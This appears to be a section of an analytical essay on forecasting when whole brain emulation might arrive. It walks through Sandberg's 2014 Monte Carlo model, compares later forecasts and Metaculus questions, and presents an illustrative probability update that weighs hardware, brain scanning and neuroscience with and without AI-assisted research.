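A forecaster with separate dates for the computer, the brain map and the working model still has to combine them. Emulation arrives with the last of the three, so the chance of having it by a given year is the chance that all three have arrived by then. If $H$, $S$ and $N$ are the years in which the hardware, the scan and the neuroscience arrive, the chance that emulation exists by year $t$ is

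$$P(T \le t) = P(H \le t) \times P(S \le t \mid H \le t) \times P(N \le t \mid H \le t,\ S \le t),$$

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose each of the three requirements has a 50% chance of being met by 2050. If they are independent, the chance that all three are met by then is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. If they are fully correlated, so that either all three are met by 2050 or none are, the chance is 50%. The real figure is probably in between, because a rich funder or a very capable AI would speed up all three, and a long recession would delay them all.

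The combined median date is usually later than the latest of the three individual medians. Suppose each date follows a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. If the dates are independent, the chance that all three have passed reaches 50% only in about 2062, when each has a 79% chance of having passed.

### How Sandberg's model works

Sandberg applied this rule in his 2014 model with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws random values for the uncertain inputs many times and counts the results. Each of his 100,000 runs goes through these steps:

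1. Draw the level of detail that an emulation needs. The draws centre on detailed electrical models, with a spread of one level either way, and each level has its own computing requirement.
2. Draw a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. Each tenfold range is equally likely, so half the budgets are below about $32 million.
3. Draw a future for price-performance. The program picks a random sample of historical prices, fits an S-shaped curve that eventually levels off, and finds the year when the budget buys enough computing. In some runs that year never comes.
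4. Draw the year when serious research on scanning and interpreting whole brains begins, within 30 years of 2014.
5. Add the time needed to develop a scanner, from a bell curve with a mean and a standard deviation of 10 years. If the draw is negative, the program drops the minus sign.
6. Add the time needed for the neuroscience, counted from the same starting year, with a standard deviation of 30 years.
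7. Record the latest of the three dates.

The scan and the neuroscience share a starting year, so they tend to be early or late together. Hardware is independent of both. If every starting year is equally likely, the scanner arrives in about 2041 on average. Sandberg chose ten years for the scanner by comparison with the Human Genome Project. Ten years now looks optimistic for a human brain, since even the fast plan for a mouse brain would take until 2031.

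By 2100, the middle 90% of the computing scenarios range from 1.3 × 10^9 to 3 × 10^46 MIPS per dollar. The top figure is physically absurd. Sandberg cites a limit of about 10^50 bits per second for a kilogram of matter, so one dollar would have to buy at least 300 kilograms of computer operating at that limit. Such high figures barely affect the arrival dates, because those runs have enough computing long before 2100, but they inflate the model's estimates of how many copies people could run.

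### What the model gives

Among runs in which emulation ever arrives, it arrives before 2040 in only 2.4%, by 2053 in 25%, by 2064 in 50% and by 2080 in 75%. Hardware arrives last in 56% of these runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%.

Anyone quoting 2064 should credit this 2014 paper and not the 2008 roadmap by Sandberg and Bostrom.

The date should also be reported with the condition that emulation ever arrives. In 20% of all runs, computing levels off before it reaches the required speed. If those runs count as failures, the chance of emulation by 2064 is 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2072. Sandberg also assumes that the neuroscience is solvable. He doesn't estimate the chance that it isn't, and says this makes no difference to the date if emulation is feasible. That is true, but it does affect the probability that emulation will exist by then. Neuroscientists surveyed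 by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median chance of around 40% that a preserved brain's structure would be enough, even in theory, to make an emulation. Multiplying by that figure would cut the chance of emulation by 2064 to 16%. That estimate may be too low, because a project could also use recordings from living brains.

Sandberg reran the model with other assumptions about computing:

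| Price data and curve | Runs where hardware never suffices | 25% by | 50% by | 75% by | Most often last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices published in 2006, levelling off | 20% | 2053 | 2064 | 2080 | Hardware (56%) |
| Prices published in 2001, levelling off | 51% | 2047 | 2059 | 2074 | Neuroscience (51%) |
| Steady exponential growth | None, given enough time | 2101 | 2115 | 2129 | Hardware |

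The older price data are more pessimistic about computing but give an earlier median, 2059, because the median leaves out failed runs. With the older data, more of the runs in which hardware would have arrived late fail because it never arrives, and the remaining runs have fast computers or modest requirements. Hardware arrives last in only 32% of successful runs, so neuroscience becomes the usual bottleneck. If failed runs are counted, the older data give a 25% chance of emulation by 2059, and the chance never reaches 50%.

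The steady-growth curve delays the median to 2115 because it follows the slow long-term trend in prices and misses the faster improvement after 2000. The choice of curve alone moves the median by half a century, and the middle halves of the first and third rows don't overlap, so each version on its own makes the date look more certain than it is. Current prices are evidence against the 2115 date. If computing power per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, $32 million would buy the hardware by about 2075, even for a model that includes the cell's chemistry and runs at 1% of its machine's peak speed.

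The units may also be wrong. Sandberg writes that emulation is unlikely to be feasible if it needs more than 10^27 MIPS, which he says is roughly a simulation of the cell's proteins. In the roadmap, simulations at about that level of detail need 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP/s, at least a million times less. This could be a harmless labeling error. But if the program compared requirements in FLOP/s with prices in MIPS, it dated the hardware about 20 doublings too late, and neuroscience should be the main bottleneck in every version.

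Sandberg calls the model largely a combination of his own guesses, and says it is useful because other people can see the assumptions and change them.

### Copies and warnings

If the hardware is ready long before the neuroscience, the first emulation arrives with a hardware overhang. Sandberg measures the overhang by the number of emulations that $1 million of computing could run at that time. When hardware comes last, the number is between 0.001 and 1, because the project can only just afford a single copy. When the scan or the neuroscience comes last, the number is usually below 1,000, although a long tail of runs reaches billions or more.

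For example, a $1 billion budget could run the detailed electrical model at 1% of peak speed from about 2043. If the neuroscience took until 2075, price-performance would have doubled about 19 more times, and one copy would need about $2,200 of computing. An organisation that had just learned to make one emulation could then run a workforce of about 460 copies for $1 million the same week.

Sandberg notes that spare computing might also go into running one emulation very fast, but the speedup is limited because all the processors must finish each time step before any can begin the next. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, the 2026 analysis cited earlier, assumes 20,000 GPUs, each of which holds 4.3 million neurons and takes about 11 microseconds to update them. With time steps of 0.1 milliseconds, running ten times faster than a brain would leave only 10 microseconds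 per step, which is too short for the update even without communication between GPUs. The analysis concludes that emulations could run at up to about five times human speed with current connections between chips.

By the same analysis, one real-time emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-class chips, mainly to hold its synapses in memory. At about $26,000 each, the price given earlier for a similar chip, they would cost $260 million to $1 billion. If that is right, a project with the largest budget in Sandberg's model could already buy the hardware, and the overhang is starting to build. The estimate includes learning but leaves out most of the cell's chemistry. It also depends on event-driven programs running efficiently across thousands of GPUs, and the analysis found no published benchmark for this.

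Forecasters on Metaculus don't seem to expect much of an overhang. In mid-2026, the estimate on Metaculus' *If and when the first whole human brain is successfully emulated* was $5,306 for an hour of the first emulation's subjective time. Renting 20,000 GPUs today would cost about $40,000 an hour, so on the current trend the price would fall to $5,306 in about five years. But Metaculus forecasts the first emulation in 2073, by which time the same trend would have cut the price to a fraction of a cent. The two forecasts are consistent only if an emulation needs far more computing than the analysis assumes, or if the price of computing starts to fall more slowly. The forecasts also come from different groups of people, and only 41 people have forecast the price.

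The order of arrival also affects how much warning there would be. If hardware comes last, researchers will be able to emulate small brains while they wait for computers large enough for a human brain. A human brain has about 1,200 times as many neurons as a mouse brain. Closing that gap on the same budget takes ten doublings of computing power, so a mouse emulation would give people about 17 years of warning.

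If neuroscience comes last, there may be little warning, because the computers and scans will already exist. The discovery that makes a mouse emulation work might also make a human one work, after only the time needed to adapt and test the model. If scanning comes last, Sandberg expects that people might make many copies of the few brains scanned by then.

### What current forecasts depend on

Other forecasts are harder to break into parts because they come without a model. Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, considered whether emulation was plausible by 2063. They listed four technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. They thought the most uncertain factors were tiny probes that could record from inside a living brain and whether the people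 involved would cooperate or compete.

They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and judged the most likely to be one in which emulation exists and people use it for moderately cooperative ends. But the most likely of four scenarios can have a probability barely above 25%, so this judgment isn't a forecast that emulation will probably exist by 2063.

Alstott (2014) argued in *Will We Hit a Wall* that most forecasts cover only a fraction of the technologies that emulation needs, and might leave out one that is slow to develop. Under the last-requirement rule, an omission can only make a forecast too early. Three independent requirements with an 80% chance each give a 51% chance of meeting all three, and adding three unlisted ones with the same odds would cut this to 26%. Energy may be one such omission, because Sandberg's dates ignore its cost. In most of his runs the first emulation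 uses far more power than a living brain, and in some it uses more than the world's current electricity production.

Alstott also showed that rough forecasts can be enough to identify a bottleneck. If one technology is expected around 2090 and another around 2045, each with a standard deviation of 15 years, the one expected around 2090 will arrive later about 98% of the time. But a forecaster can split the problem into too many parts. Dividing the neuroscience into ten parts and multiplying their probabilities will give a tiny number, even if one discovery would settle most of the parts together.

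The most detailed recent forecast is from Maximilian Schons in Asimov Press. If researchers first emulate a brain of under a million neurons, he expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these budgets and dates optimistic, and says the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later, between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. He estimates that the first human brain map alone would cost about $100 billion at current equipment prices, so his budget assumes that those prices will fall.

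The three publications that agree on "decades" amount to roughly one estimate, because two of them draw on the third, the report that Schons led. The Allen Institute was describing that report when it gave its estimate of "a few decades," and the 2026 analysis of emulation and AI relies on it for the dates that assume no advanced AI.

| Forecast | Date or chance | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
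| Sandberg, 2014 | 50% by 2064 | Computing becomes fast enough and the neuroscience is solvable |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Plausible by 2063 | Probes for living brains; how far people cooperate |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, surveyed in 2024 | Median 2125 | Each neuroscientist's own assumptions |
| Schons, 2026 | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later | A small brain works first; large budgets; AI speeds up only some steps |
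| *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, 2026 | Decades away | No human-level AI |
| The same analysis | A year or more after human-level AI | Superintelligent AI does the research; about $10 billion of equipment |
| Metaculus, first full emulation | November 2073 | Each forecaster's own assumptions |
| Metaculus, mind uploading within five years of human-level AI | 4.5% | Human-level AI has arrived |

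The forecasts also cover different kinds of emulation. Schons expects a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, whereas Eth and colleagues considered an emulation with one person's thoughts, memories and skills. A generic brain could arrive much sooner, because nobody would need a complete scan of any one person.

### If AI does the research

The forecasts differ most in whether they assume that advanced AI does the work. Schons expects AI to speed up some steps a great deal, but doubts that the gains will multiply across dozens of steps that have to happen in order. Much of the work is on living or preserved tissue, and its speed is limited by how fast the chemical reactions run.

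*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* reaches the same conclusion about the tissue, then estimates how long the physical steps would take if superintelligent AI removed every other delay. Learning the rules by which neurons and synapses change would take 3 to 12 months, partly because neurons grown in a dish need one to three months to mature before each round of experiments. Scanning a mouse, emulating it and checking the result would take 2 to 4 months, and scanning a human would take another 2 to 4. These steps have to happen mostly in sequence, so the total is 7 to 20 months.

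Like most plans, this estimate assumes that each step goes roughly as intended. The analysis allows for "several years" in its summary. The scan is one step that could go wrong. It would take 16,000 microscopes working for a year, or 64,000 for three months, if each combined the best speed with the best resolution. But the fast microscopes don't yet resolve enough detail. At the speed researchers have demonstrated at the right resolution, the three-month scan would need 3.6 million microscopes. A superintelligent AI might well design better microscopes, but someone would still have to build them.

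Metaculus users are far more doubtful. *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened* (will_aldred, 2024) uses artificial general intelligence (AGI) to mean AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Its forecast was 1% in November 2025 and 4.5% the following July. Part of the gap with the analysis probably comes from the different starting point, since an AI that merely matches people would not remove every delay outside the laboratory. Someone would also have to be willing to pay about $10 billion for an emulation, when by the analysis's own estimate AI would do the same thinking far more cheaply. The question had only 76 forecasters in November, so the rise could reflect a few people changing their minds.

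Metaculus users give emulation a roughly 1% chance of arriving before any other human-level AI. The site will void the question if neither kind has succeeded before 2060. In a comment on the prediction market *Conditional on no AGI, will a human brain be uploaded before 2053*, a user called DanielEth, apparently the Eth of the 2014 paper, put the chance of emulation coming first at around 3%. Both forecasts are about the order of arrival, and a low chance of coming first doesn't mean that emulation will come late. If AI reached human level in 2035 and then helped to produce an emulation in 2045, emulation would come second but still arrive earlier than nearly everyone in the table expects.

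A forecaster who wants a single number has to weigh the two cases:

$$P(\text{emulation}) = P(\text{AI})\,P(\text{emulation} \mid \text{AI}) + P(\text{no AI})\,P(\text{emulation} \mid \text{no AI}).$$

Here "AI" means AI that does most of the research, early enough to matter. Its probability depends heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets put general AI in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gives 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of work, so two people who both say they are "assuming AGI" may expect it 69 years apart. Emulation research would need AI somewhere between the survey's two definitions, since it takes skilled hands or robots as well as good ideas.

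### An update with 2026 inputs

The numbers below illustrate how to update the calculation. They are not a new forecast, because the most important inputs are still guesses.

Hardware is the easiest input to replace. This estimate uses Sandberg's distribution for the level of detail required, centred on an electrical model that needs 10^21 FLOP/s, and assumes a $1 billion budget and software that runs at 1% of the hardware's peak speed. At the prices and doubling time given earlier, hardware for that level and everything simpler becomes affordable by 2043, which covers about 70% of the draws. Hardware for nearly all the rest becomes affordable by 2071, but prices may not keep falling that fast, so 90% by 2075 is more prudent.

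Unlike Sandberg's model, this estimate includes the cost of the scan. Under the earlier mapping estimates, the cost of mapping a human brain falls to $10 billion in 2038, 2051 or the late 2070s, depending on the starting cost and how fast it falls. A 40% chance of reaching that cost by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2075 roughly fit those dates.

Nothing comparable is available for the neuroscience, so the table uses an assumed 10% chance that it works by 2050 and 35% by 2075. These figures account for the possibility that it never works. The table uses higher assumed figures for both the scan and the neuroscience if AI does most of the research from 2040 onwards.

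| Requirement | By 2050, without AI from 2040 | By 2050, with AI from 2040 | By 2075, without AI from 2040 | By 2075, with AI from 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 70% | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Scan | 40% | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Neuroscience | 10% | 30% | 35% | 65% |
| All three, if independent | 3% | 13% | 24% | 53% |
| All three, if fully correlated | 10% | 30% | 35% | 65% |

If the two cases are equally likely and the requirements are independent, emulation has an 8% chance by 2050 and a 38% chance by 2075. If the requirements are fully correlated, the chances are 20% and 50%. The lower figures are probably closer, because advanced AI is one of the main reasons the requirements would arrive together, and the table already treats it separately.

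The same table shows where better information would help. If the hardware were certain to be ready by 2050, the 8% would rise only to 11%. It would rise to 14% if the scan were certain, and to 35% if the neuroscience were certain. A forecaster would therefore learn much more from one good experiment on whether a brain model predicts the effect of silencing a neuron than from another year of data on chip prices.

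The most informative result in the next decade would be a validated emulation of a fly or a larval zebrafish, which the Allen Institute expects by 2034. Averaging the two cases, the table gives a 20% chance that the neuroscience for a human will be ready by 2050. Suppose that in worlds where it will be, a small animal works by 2034 with 80% probability, and that in other worlds the figure is 30%. A success by 2034 would then raise the 20% to

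$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.3} = 40\%,$$

and a failure would lower it to about 7%. The 80% and 30% are guesses too, but writing them down in advance makes it harder to explain away a disappointing result afterwards.

Progress in mapping the mouse brain would test the scanning estimate. According to Asimov Press, a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. The cost per neuron will be more useful than whether the programme meets its dates, because forecasters can use it to estimate the cost of scanning a human brain.

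Some discoveries would make the forecast later. Schons mentions that an accurate model might need hundreds of molecular labels for each neuron. Expansion microscopy can currently show four to six kinds of molecule at a time, and up to 20 with repeated staining. If an emulation needed 200, a project would have to image the whole brain about 40 times, and most of the scan's cost would rise in proportion. The computing requirement would probably rise too, because the project would be measuring the extra molecules in order to include them in the model.

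If AI systems start to find rules for how synapses change, and those rules hold up in new tissue, the forecaster should put more weight on the columns with AI. Another human-scale simulation with generated wiring should hardly change the forecast.
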